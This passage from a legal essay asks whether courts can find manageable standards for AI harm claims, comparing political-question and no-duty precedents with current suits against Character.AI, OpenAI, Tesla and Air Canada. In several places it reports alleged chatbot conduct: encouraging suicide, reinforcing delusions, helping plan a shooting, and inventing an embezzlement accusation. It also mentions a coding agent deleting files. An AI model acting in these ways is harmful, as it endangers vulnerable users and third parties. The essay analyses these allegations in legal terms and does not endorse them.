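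The result does not show that Gibson was wrong. Utah law forbids purposeful favouritism whether or not it succeeds, and Gibson compared Map C with the alternatives on the same past votes, which requires no forecast. The result is a much bigger problem for tests like the North Carolina trial court's, which required plaintiffs to prove that the advantage would last.

### Baseline, threshold, prediction and remedy

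A standard for AI claims will face the same difficulties. No one can call the PocketOS deletion wrongful without a baseline. A court might compare the agent's conduct with what a careful human engineer would have done, what other coding agents do, or the safety rules that the company wrote for itself. The company's own rules would most closely match Kagan's approach, but Roberts's objection also applies here, because a company could lower its baseline by promising less.

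A threshold can be a number or a word like "reasonable". A number looks safer to a judge who fears inconsistent verdicts, but it is only as reliable as the measure it is applied to, as Utah's 2% limit showed. Somebody would also have to justify choosing 2% over 1% or 5%. "Reasonable" lets a jury decide where to draw the line, which the common law already allows in injury suits.

Prediction is less of a problem when the harm has already happened. A rental firm that lost its bookings must show what would have happened if the defendant had taken more care, but not what the agent will do next year. Experts used ensembles of thousands of maps to answer a similar counterfactual question, and they may be able to run a model many times on the same task in much the same way. A plaintiff who wants to stop a release has a harder case to prove, because the court must forecast the behaviour of a product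 that its developer may change within weeks.

The remedy was awkward in every gerrymandering case that the plaintiffs won. A judge who strikes down a map shortly before an election has to replace it, and any replacement helps one party. Kennedy noted in *Vieth* that even simple criteria like compactness have political effects when a court uses them to grant relief. An order to retrain or withdraw an AI model would raise a similar problem, because it would affect everyone who uses the model, most of whom would have had no say in the case.

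## Injury suits refused for want of a standard

*Rucho* gives judges no reason to refuse an ordinary negligence suit. But ten years before that decision, a federal appeals court threw out a negligence suit over a truck accident, partly because it could find no manageable standard for judging the driver.

### The fuel convoy

On 22 May 2004, a US Army convoy set out to take jet fuel from a base north of Baghdad to another in western Iraq. Kellogg, Brown & Root (KBR), a civilian contractor, supplied about fifteen tankers and their drivers, and the Army put gun trucks between them. According to Judge Marcus (2009) in *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root Service, Inc*, the Army's convoy commander set the speed at 50 to 60 miles per hour and told drivers to stay 100 metres apart, each in the tyre tracks of the vehicle ahead. The Army also chose the road, which was winding, full of potholes and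 often attacked by insurgents, but the alternatives looked worse.

One of the tankers left the road on an S-shaped bend and rolled over. The driver, David Irvine, escaped serious injury. The crash threw out Sergeant Keith Carmichael, whom the Army had assigned to guard the truck. The truck pinned him partly beneath it for six or seven minutes, and he suffered severe brain damage from lack of oxygen. He never regained consciousness.

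KBR's own review board concluded that Irvine had taken the curve too fast and had not been paying attention. Carmichael's wife, Annette, sued KBR and Irvine for negligence in a Georgia state court. KBR moved the case to federal court, where the political question doctrine applies. The trial judge at first thought it was too early to say whether the doctrine barred the suit, but dismissed the case once the parties had gathered their evidence. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, affirmed the dismissal in June 2009.

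Marcus relied on the first two *Baker* factors. The Constitution gives military decisions to Congress and the President, and a jury could not judge Irvine's driving without also judging the speed, spacing and route the Army had chosen. Marcus also found no manageable standard. Jurors usually ask what a reasonable driver would have done. Here they would have had to ask that about a driver whose exact speed and path the Army controlled, and common sense could not help them, because slowing down might have exposed the convoy to attack.

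The point about common sense is weak on its own. Jurors have no everyday experience of brain surgery either, and courts let them judge surgeons with the help of expert witnesses. The jury would also have had a rough baseline, since every vehicle ahead of Irvine's had taken the same bend under the same orders without rolling over. Marcus called that argument "much too facile", because oil on the road or the ordered speed might have caused the crash. Those are real doubts about what happened, but juries resolve similar doubts in many road accident cases.

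KBR's likely defence was a bigger obstacle. A staff sergeant riding ahead said that his vehicle had jolted at the same spot and that its driver had radioed a warning, but the commander had not slowed the convoy. There was also evidence that the Army told guards not to wear seat belts because the belts made it harder to aim. KBR would have blamed these decisions for the injury. The jury would then have had to decide whether a commander in hostile territory had reasonably weighed the danger of a bend against the danger of an ambush.

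Judge Phyllis Kravitch agreed with Marcus about the driving but would have let a claim that KBR had overworked Irvine proceed. His time cards showed 76 hours of work in the six days before the accident. American rules forbid commercial drivers to drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days, and KBR allegedly required its drivers to follow them. A KBR employee had testified that KBR's foremen, rather than the Army, picked the drivers. Under Georgia law, a jury could hold an employer liable for exhausting a driver even if the driver had not been negligent. The majority answered that Irvine had spent much of that time on light duties or in a bunker, and that nobody could blame fatigue for the accident without first ruling out the Army's decisions as the cause.

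The majority may have been right that fatigue would be hard to prove. Still, Kravitch had found a workable standard. Regulators had already chosen a number for the decision, which the company seems to have made by itself. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the family's lawyers, Law and Moran (2009), told the Supreme Court that the crash happened on a "routine convoy". The Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the Justice Department (2014).

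### A plane crash and an electrified shower

Two years before *Carmichael*, the same appeals court had let another wartime negligence suit go ahead. *McMahon v. Presidential Airways* (2007) was brought by the families of three soldiers who died when a plane run by Presidential, a contractor, hit a mountain in Afghanistan. The families said that Presidential had chosen a crew with little experience of such terrain and had planned the route badly. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that the conditions were unlike "flying over Kansas on a sunny day", but thought negligence law was flexible enough to deal with them. It suggested that courts could not, for example, develop a standard of reasonable care for an infantry assault on a fortified outpost.

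Under the contract, the military chose where and when the planes flew, while Presidential supplied the crews, supervised safety and could refuse any mission it thought unsafe. A jury could therefore find fault with the company without finding fault with the military. The ruling was provisional, since the parties had gathered almost no evidence. Marcus used both points to distinguish *Carmichael*, the convoy case, and the distinction is fair. But it suggests that the difficulty there came from the Army's part in the accident, and that courts could have applied negligence law to a dangerous road.

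The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, analysed the problem in more detail in a suit over the death of Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth. In January 2008, an ungrounded water pump electrocuted Maseth in the shower of his barracks near Baghdad. Soldiers in the building had already complained of shocks. KBR did maintenance there under contracts with the military, and Maseth's parents alleged that the company had either installed the pump badly or failed to deal with it when responding to the complaints.

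Judge Smith (2013), in *Cheryl Harris v. Kellogg Brown & Root Services*, thought the contracts could supply the standard of care. One of them required completed electrical work to operate "in a safe manner". The parents took this to mean American and British safety codes, while KBR said it referred to no particular standard. Courts routinely settle such disagreements. Military officers might have to testify about what the phrase meant, but the court would not need to ask whether the military should have demanded more.

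Dividing the blame was harder, because the military had known about the bad wiring and had housed soldiers there anyway, considering missiles and mortars the greater danger. Juries in Texas and Tennessee assign a percentage of the fault to everyone who contributed to an injury, including people the plaintiff cannot sue. Under either state's law, a jury would have had to decide how careless the military had been, and Smith did not think a court could supervise that judgment. Pennsylvania still applied joint and several liability to a death in 2008, so the parents could collect all their damages from KBR without the jury having to assign the military a share.

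Even under Texas or Tennessee law, Smith would have removed only the damages that depended on percentages, unless Maseth himself had been careless. In that case, the whole suit would have failed. The two sides then argued over which state's law applied, citing evidence such as Maseth's Tennessee mortgage and Pittsburgh mobile number. The Supreme Court refused to hear KBR's appeal in January 2015, as SCOTUSblog's *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc. v. Harris* records. Later that year, in *Harris et al v. Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc*, trial judge Fischer chose Pennsylvania law.

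It is a little absurd for a claim's fitness for court to depend on a soldier's home state. But Smith's analysis identifies the problem precisely, and most AI cases do not have it. In the PocketOS case, for example, everyone who might share the blame is a private company or person.

### Climate change as a nuisance

In September 2009, two federal courts disagreed about whether courts could apply nuisance law to climate change. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares, such as the right to clean water.

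In *Connecticut v. American Electric Power*, eight states, New York City and three land trusts asked a court to order a group of large power companies to cap their carbon dioxide emissions and then cut them every year for at least a decade. The trial judge dismissed the suit as a political question, but on 21 September the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed. It pointed out that courts had been deciding pollution disputes between states for a century, including Georgia's complaint in 1907 about fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. Courts in those cases had asked whether the harm was unreasonable, and the Second Circuit thought a judge could ask the same about carbon dioxide.

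Kivalina, an Inupiat village of about 400 people on the Alaskan coast, was losing its land to winter storms because sea ice no longer protected it. The village sued two dozen oil, coal and power companies for the cost of moving, which it put at up to $400 million. On 30 September 2009, Judge Saundra Armstrong of the federal trial court in northern California dismissed the claim. In earlier pollution cases, a few identifiable polluters had damaged a definite area, whereas people all over the world had been warming the climate for more than a century. A jury would have to weigh the value of producing energy against the harm, and Armstrong found no standard for doing so. The jury would also have to decide who should bear the cost, which she thought was a decision for the elected branches. She also held that the village lacked standing.

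Armstrong seems more persuasive about causation than about reasonableness. Nobody could trace a particular company's emissions to the erosion of one village, but judges and juries weigh usefulness against harm in every serious nuisance case. The two results are also the opposite of what one would expect from *Gilligan* and *Scheuer*, since the village lost though it wanted only money, and the states won though they wanted a court to supervise years of emission cuts.

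Higher courts later decided both cases on other grounds. The Supreme Court ruled against the states in 2011 because the Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency power over carbon dioxide, which displaced judge-made federal nuisance law. The Justices split four to four on whether the courts could hear the case, which left no precedent on manageability. The Ninth Circuit ended Kivalina's suit in 2012, also on the ground of displacement. The concern about judges setting standards remained, however, because Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's 2011 opinion for the Court added that an expert agency is better equipped than a judge to set emission limits.

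The Supreme Court had not ruled on nuisance claims under state law, so cities and counties turned to those claims. The city and county of Boulder sued Suncor and Exxon Mobil in a Colorado court in 2018, and Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in 2025. The companies have asked the US Supreme Court to block the suit, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit* (2026). They argue that federal law bars state claims over worldwide emissions, and the Trump administration supports them, according to Thakore and Kim's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court to* (2026). The Justices heard argument on 5 October 2026 and do not appear to have ruled yet.

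More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling. According to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026), the suits accuse the companies of misleading the public about climate change. That makes the companies' conduct easier to judge, since a jury can decide whether a statement was deceptive without deciding how much oil it is reasonable to sell. Causation remains as hard to prove as it was for Kivalina. Someone who alleges that an AI developer lied about its safety tests would have a similar advantage over someone who alleges that the developer should never have built the model.

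### No duty to teach or counsel well

State judges can reject a claim for much the same reasons, without mentioning justiciability, by holding that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty of care. The case then ends before a jury hears it.

The best-known examples involve schools. Peter W. graduated from high school in San Francisco at eighteen with the reading ability of a ten-year-old. He sued the school district for failing to notice his difficulties, putting him in classes where he could not read the books, and moving him up every year anyway. In 1976 a California appeals court held that the district owed him no legal duty of care. The court wrote that classroom teaching offers "no readily acceptable standards of care, or cause, or injury". Experts disagreed about how to teach, and a child's reading also depends on home, health and temperament. The court also feared that disappointed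 students and parents would bring claims "in countless numbers".

New York's highest court rejected a similar claim in *Donohue v. Copiague Union Free School District* (1979), but for a different reason. Edward Donohue had graduated without being able to read or write well enough to fill in a job application. The court said it might well be possible to devise a standard for teachers, since doctors, lawyers and engineers have one. It rejected the claim because it did not want judges reviewing the daily running of public schools, which the state had entrusted to school boards and education officials.

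That policy led to a harsh result in *Hoffman v. Board of Education*, later the same year. A school psychologist had placed a boy with a speech defect in a class for children with intellectual disabilities and recommended retesting his intelligence within two years. The school did not retest him for more than a decade, and he turned out to have normal intelligence. The court overturned his damages award by four votes to three, even though a jury could have judged the school by its own psychologist's written advice.

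Later developments make the California court's doubts about standards look exaggerated. Under the federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, judges regularly decide whether a school has given a disabled child an adequate programme. The Supreme Court held in *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017) that the programme must be "reasonably calculated" to let the child make progress appropriate to the child's circumstances. This test is about as vague as negligence, and courts apply it. Congress has given them a norm, which Roberts found missing in *Rucho*.

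A specific promise can also supply a standard. Kevin Ross, a basketball player, left Creighton University with the reading skills of a twelve-year-old. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected his claim that the university had taught him badly, but let him sue for breach of contract because he alleged that Creighton had promised him tutoring and then given him no real chance to use it. A court could find out whether he had received the tutoring without assessing its quality.

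In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the court went further and refused a claim over a death. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large church in Los Angeles County, killed himself in 1979. Pastors had counselled him. A few weeks before his death, while he was in hospital after an overdose, he told two of them he was sorry it had failed, and they did not pass this on. His parents said the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

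California's supreme court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to prevent a suicide. In earlier cases, hospitals had been liable for failing to prevent one, but they had the patient in their care and the pastors in this case did not. The legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules for counsellors, and the court did not want to discourage people from offering help. It also thought that any standard of pastoral care would depend on each church's theology, which would make a duty impractical and perhaps unconstitutional.

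The argument from theology does not fully answer the parents' claim. They wanted a duty to refer a suicidal person to a doctor, and a court can decide whether a pastor did that without judging what makes good spiritual advice. Two Justices would have recognised a limited duty and still ruled for the church, because the evidence did not show that the pastors had breached it. Their approach seems better because it would have given the church the same victory without barring a stronger case.

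### Which AI claims are most exposed

No court appears to have dismissed a claim over harm from AI as a political question. This is only mildly reassuring, because such claims are recent and defendants usually have other objections to raise first.

Suppose a contractor supplies the Army with an AI model that plans supply routes, and the model sends a truck down a mined road. If the Army had decided how much danger to accept in the model's routes in exchange for speed, a jury could hardly call the route careless without criticising the Army, and the contractor would cite *Carmichael*. Annette Carmichael also claimed in that case that KBR had trained Irvine badly, and she lost on this partly because KBR had taken its course materials from Army manuals. A developer that had trained its model on military data and doctrine could make the same argument. The plaintiff would do better with a claim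 like the one in *Harris*, for instance that the contractor had delivered a version of the model that failed the tests in its contract.

A recent Supreme Court decision should help such plaintiffs. In 2016 a suicide bomber wounded a soldier, Winston Hencely, at a US base in Afghanistan. Hencely sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber, for supervising him badly. The lower courts held that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, the state law on which Hencely relied. Six Justices disagreed in *Hencely v. Fluor*, in an opinion by Thomas (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the Court held that claims arising from combat activities are pre-empted only when the contractor's conduct counts as the government's own, and Fluor had allegedly gone against the government's instructions.

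*Hencely* was about pre-emption, so *Carmichael* still binds federal courts in Georgia, Florida and Alabama. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent shared Marcus's concern that Fluor would probably blame the military, and the court would then have to evaluate how the military had weighed the risks of employing the bomber. The majority let the claim proceed anyway, which suggests that the Court might read *Carmichael* narrowly if it ever took up the question. Responsibility may also be easier to divide with an AI system than it was in the convoy, if the system's logs record which settings the contractor chose and which the Army changed.

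A suit to stop the development of more powerful AI would have much worse prospects. In federal court, the plaintiff would first have to base standing on a future risk. The judge would then have to decide how much danger society should accept in return for the benefits, and afterwards supervise a whole industry. Armstrong declined to make a choice close to this one in *Kivalina*. The Second Circuit replied that courts have always been able to ask whether a harm is unreasonable, but that reply has less force for AI because nobody has a unit for the danger of a model, whereas engineers can measure the gas at issue in *American Electric Power* at the chimney.

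On the other hand, Congress has passed nothing like the Clean Air Act for AI models, so a judge could not dispose of the suit the way the Supreme Court did with the climate case in 2011. The judge might have to rule directly on whether a standard exists. A narrower claim would avoid most of these difficulties. A court could order one company to stop selling one coding agent until the agent asks before deleting files, and could easily check whether the company had obeyed.

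A suit over an AI tutor that left a child unable to read would invite comparison with *Peter W.* The company would say that home life and health also affect reading, and that experts still disagree about how to teach it. But the company would probably have a record of every lesson and could compare thousands of pupils who had used different versions of the tutor, so the cause of the failure might be much easier to establish than it was in 1976. The New York court's reasoning in *Donohue* does not protect a private company that sells software to parents, though it might apply if a public school chose the tutor and directed its use. Parents could also sue over any specific promise the company had made, as Ross did.

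Whether a court can find a standard for judging a chatbot's advice depends largely on whether there is a right answer. If a chatbot tells someone to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, any pharmacist can say what the dose should have been. If it encourages someone to leave a marriage and they regret it, no profession has an agreed standard for that advice, and a judge would probably find no duty.

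Chatbot conversations with users in despair are a harder case, and families have already sued over suicides that followed such conversations. A developer can argue, as the church did, that it runs no hospital and has no control over the user, but the points about theology and the licensing exemption for clergy do not help it. A company can also run thousands of tests of how its chatbot answers a suicidal user before anyone in danger talks to it, whereas the pastors had to respond to Nally as best they could.

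## How courts have handled AI claims so far

Courts have begun to rule on claims about chatbots and driving software, mostly at an early stage. If a defendant files a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy. Once the parties have gathered their evidence, either can seek summary judgment, which the judge grants if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Cases that survive both stages can go to a jury, but most settle first.

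| Case | Main arguments against the claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The chatbot's output is free speech; the app is not a product; the company owed no duty | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, then the parties settled |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Nobody took the output as fact; no carelessness; no loss | OpenAI won on summary judgment |
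| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The chatbot answers for itself; the correct rule was elsewhere on the website | The customer won |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | The driver caused the crash | Jury verdict against Tesla, now on appeal |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related suits | ChatGPT is a service; the user misused it; federal law gives immunity for other people's content | Apparently no ruling on these defences |
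| The Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI | A similar case in state court should go first | The judge refused to pause or dismiss the suit |
| The Florida State University shooting suit | OpenAI could not have known; it had no duty to warn; free speech | Motion to dismiss apparently undecided |

### Character.AI as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had once worked. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human, failed to check users' ages and let the characters have sexual conversations with children. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

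In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the suit proceed but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. According to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a Center for Humane Technology statement from Garcia's side, claims survived against the company, its two founders and Google.

Character.AI had argued that its app was not a product. Good precedent supported treating words differently from goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The same court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because pilots use them as tools. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where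 they concerned ideas its characters expressed.

That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check. It is much harder to apply to a character that tells a child it loves him, because the company designed the character to talk that way and the harm came through what it told him. A court would need to explain the distinction further before it had what Fallon calls analytical bite.

The company also relied on the First Amendment, which limits a court's power to award damages for protected speech. Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, but the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence. Her ruling was narrower than Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, suggests when it describes her as deciding that a chatbot's output is not protected because no human intention lies behind it. She did allow the company to assert its users'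 First Amendment rights.

On the duty of care, Conway applied Florida's rule that someone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take care towards the people inside it. In *Nally*, the pastoral counselling case, the pastors had tried to help a man who was already in danger, while Garcia alleged that Character.AI had created the danger by releasing its app to children. The two courts were also applying different states' laws.

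In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the company had been careless, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order, which does not bind other judges.

### Two decisions on accuracy

*Garcia* was one of several AI cases that moved forward in the same month. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) covers topics including defective chatbots, defamation by ChatGPT (*Walters v. OpenAI*), and discriminatory algorithms (*Mobley v. Workday*). *Walters* came closer than *Garcia* to deciding what reasonable care requires of a developer.

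In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The response included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights, had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court.

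The court refused to dismiss Walters's claim against OpenAI in January 2024. In May 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it. She also found that Walters had no recoverable loss and had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had the greater degree of fault required for statements about public figures.

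Cason judged negligence by Georgia's ordinary test for publishers, which is whether the defendant followed the procedures a reasonable publisher in its position would have used. Walters offered no evidence of what those procedures were. He argued in effect that releasing a chatbot that can make such a mistake at all is careless. Cason answered that this would impose liability without fault. She also noted OpenAI's work to reduce errors and warn about them.

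So the court had a standard, and Walters lost because he had no evidence about what it required. An expert who described a feasible filter for accusations against real people would have given Cason something to weigh. Her reasoning about strict liability seems right, but her reliance on the warnings may not help developers for long, since they now advertise their systems for work where accuracy matters.

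*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a claim against a deployer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page the chatbot linked to contradicted this, and the airline refused a refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes online.

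Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. He asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and found that it had not. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

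A Canadian small-claims decision does not bind American courts. Rivers could also easily check the chatbot's answer against the correct rule, which Air Canada had published itself, and he had little to weigh in the airline's favor because it gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. The case is still a useful example of a tribunal deciding whether a company took reasonable care without asking why its AI system produced a false statement.

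### A jury divides the blame

The fullest jury test so far of a claim about an AI system arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

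Tesla blamed McGee because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla had also always maintained that Autopilot did not replace an attentive driver. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention poorly and oversold what it could do. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm that analysed the verdict, also thought Tesla's descriptions of Autopilot made bold claims.

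Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on Tesla's motion for summary judgment, rejecting some claims but holding that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defectively designed, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains. Florida law let the jurors judge the design either by an ordinary consumer's expectations or by weighing its risks against its benefits.

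In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share of such losses, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million total, or about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the amount Tesla owed to about $243 million.

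Smith, the judge in *Harris*, had doubted that a court could supervise how a jury divided blame between a contractor and the Army. Dividing blame between a driver and a carmaker didn't pose that problem, because jurors were free to criticise both. But nobody can show that 33% was more accurate than 25% or 40%. The jury gave no reasons for the figure, and each percentage point was worth $1.29 million.

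Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), the company argued that the verdict conflicted with Florida law, due process and common sense, and that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026).

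The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the court that dismissed *Carmichael*. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged it to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They argued that excessive awards hold back useful innovation. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it were based on the full $129 million, the punitive award would not change. The court can settle that legal question without reconsidering whether Autopilot was defective.

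### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), describe it as the first wrongful death suit against the company. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Juries often hear arguments of this kind about causation and fault.

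In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve such cases from Los Angeles and San Francisco to proceed together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco.

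One of the newest claims came from Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Habib alleges that it acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that ChatGPT had persuaded his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI would presumably dispute that ChatGPT caused the death, and a jury would have to assess the effect of long conversations on a particular child rather than judge a single bad answer.

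OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that the company's design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, were defects. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the families could still claim negligence, because service providers can also owe a duty of reasonable care. The dispute is therefore largely about which standard applies.

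Schulman does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or set a trial date. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and warned that he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

A federal judge's procedural ruling is more revealing. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man with paranoid delusions, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates blame ChatGPT. Adams's estate sued in California state court and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, and both allege failure to warn and defective design, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the state case was over.

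In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI over its chatbot's role. He explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known different things about the dangers to users and to other people. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he also observed that federal courts routinely handle negligence and product liability claims. He plainly did not expect AI to make those claims unfamiliar to courts, though he was not deciding whether they have manageable standards.

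Judges have also given temporary relief. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the stalking case, a San Francisco judge ordered in April that the alleged stalker's account stay blocked and that OpenAI give his chat logs to Doe's lawyers within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account. Compliance with such an order is easy to check, unlike compliance with the general safeguards against delusion that Doe also wants.

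The next cases may involve more definite errors. In October, a couple sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A neurologist could tell a jury whether the schedule was safe.

### The Florida State University shooting

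In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one of them has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, and that the widow replied that free speech does not protect the company's conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

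OpenAI has a strong argument against a duty to warn. American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime. California requires therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable victim, but in 1991 a Florida appeals court refused to impose a similar duty on a psychiatrist, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. That reasoning is close to a concern about manageability, although the court was ruling on duty. A company deciding which of its millions of users to report would have to make much the same prediction.

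But the argument does not fully rebut the allegation that ChatGPT helped to plan the shooting. If ChatGPT did help, the widow can say that OpenAI added to the danger and cite the Florida rule on foreseeable zones of risk that Conway applied in *Garcia*. Her difficulty would then be showing that the danger was foreseeable. Someone who asks when a building is busiest may be planning a murder or trying to avoid crowds, so foreseeability would depend heavily on the rest of the conversation.

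OpenAI's claim that it could not have known would be less convincing in the suits over a mass shooting in Canada. According to the complaints, as Edelson PC summarises them, OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the police about the shooter and only closed the account. The shooter then allegedly opened another and carried on. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. If the allegations are true, the plaintiffs can use the judgement of OpenAI's own staff as a baseline. They would still have to persuade a judge that the company owed the victims a duty.

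The free-speech defence also depends on what the company knew. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI concedes no such intent, so the widow cannot rely on *Rice* alone. Still, the court in *Rice* refused to treat instructions as automatically protected just because they consist of words.

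### State attorneys general

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and has contributed to shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The first dispute was over which court should hear the case, and in September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

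Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, each in a court of their own state: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight share outside lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common.

The states' main accusation is that OpenAI promised safety it did not deliver, especially to parents. As in the climate deception suits, a court need not decide how much risk is reasonable. For example, the states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and OpenAI's records should show how much it devoted. Vaguer statements will be harder to judge. The states also object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and a company can usually defend words like those as ordinary sales talk. Defending them too vigorously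 would be awkward for OpenAI, because it won the Walters case partly by showing that it had told users not to rely on ChatGPT.

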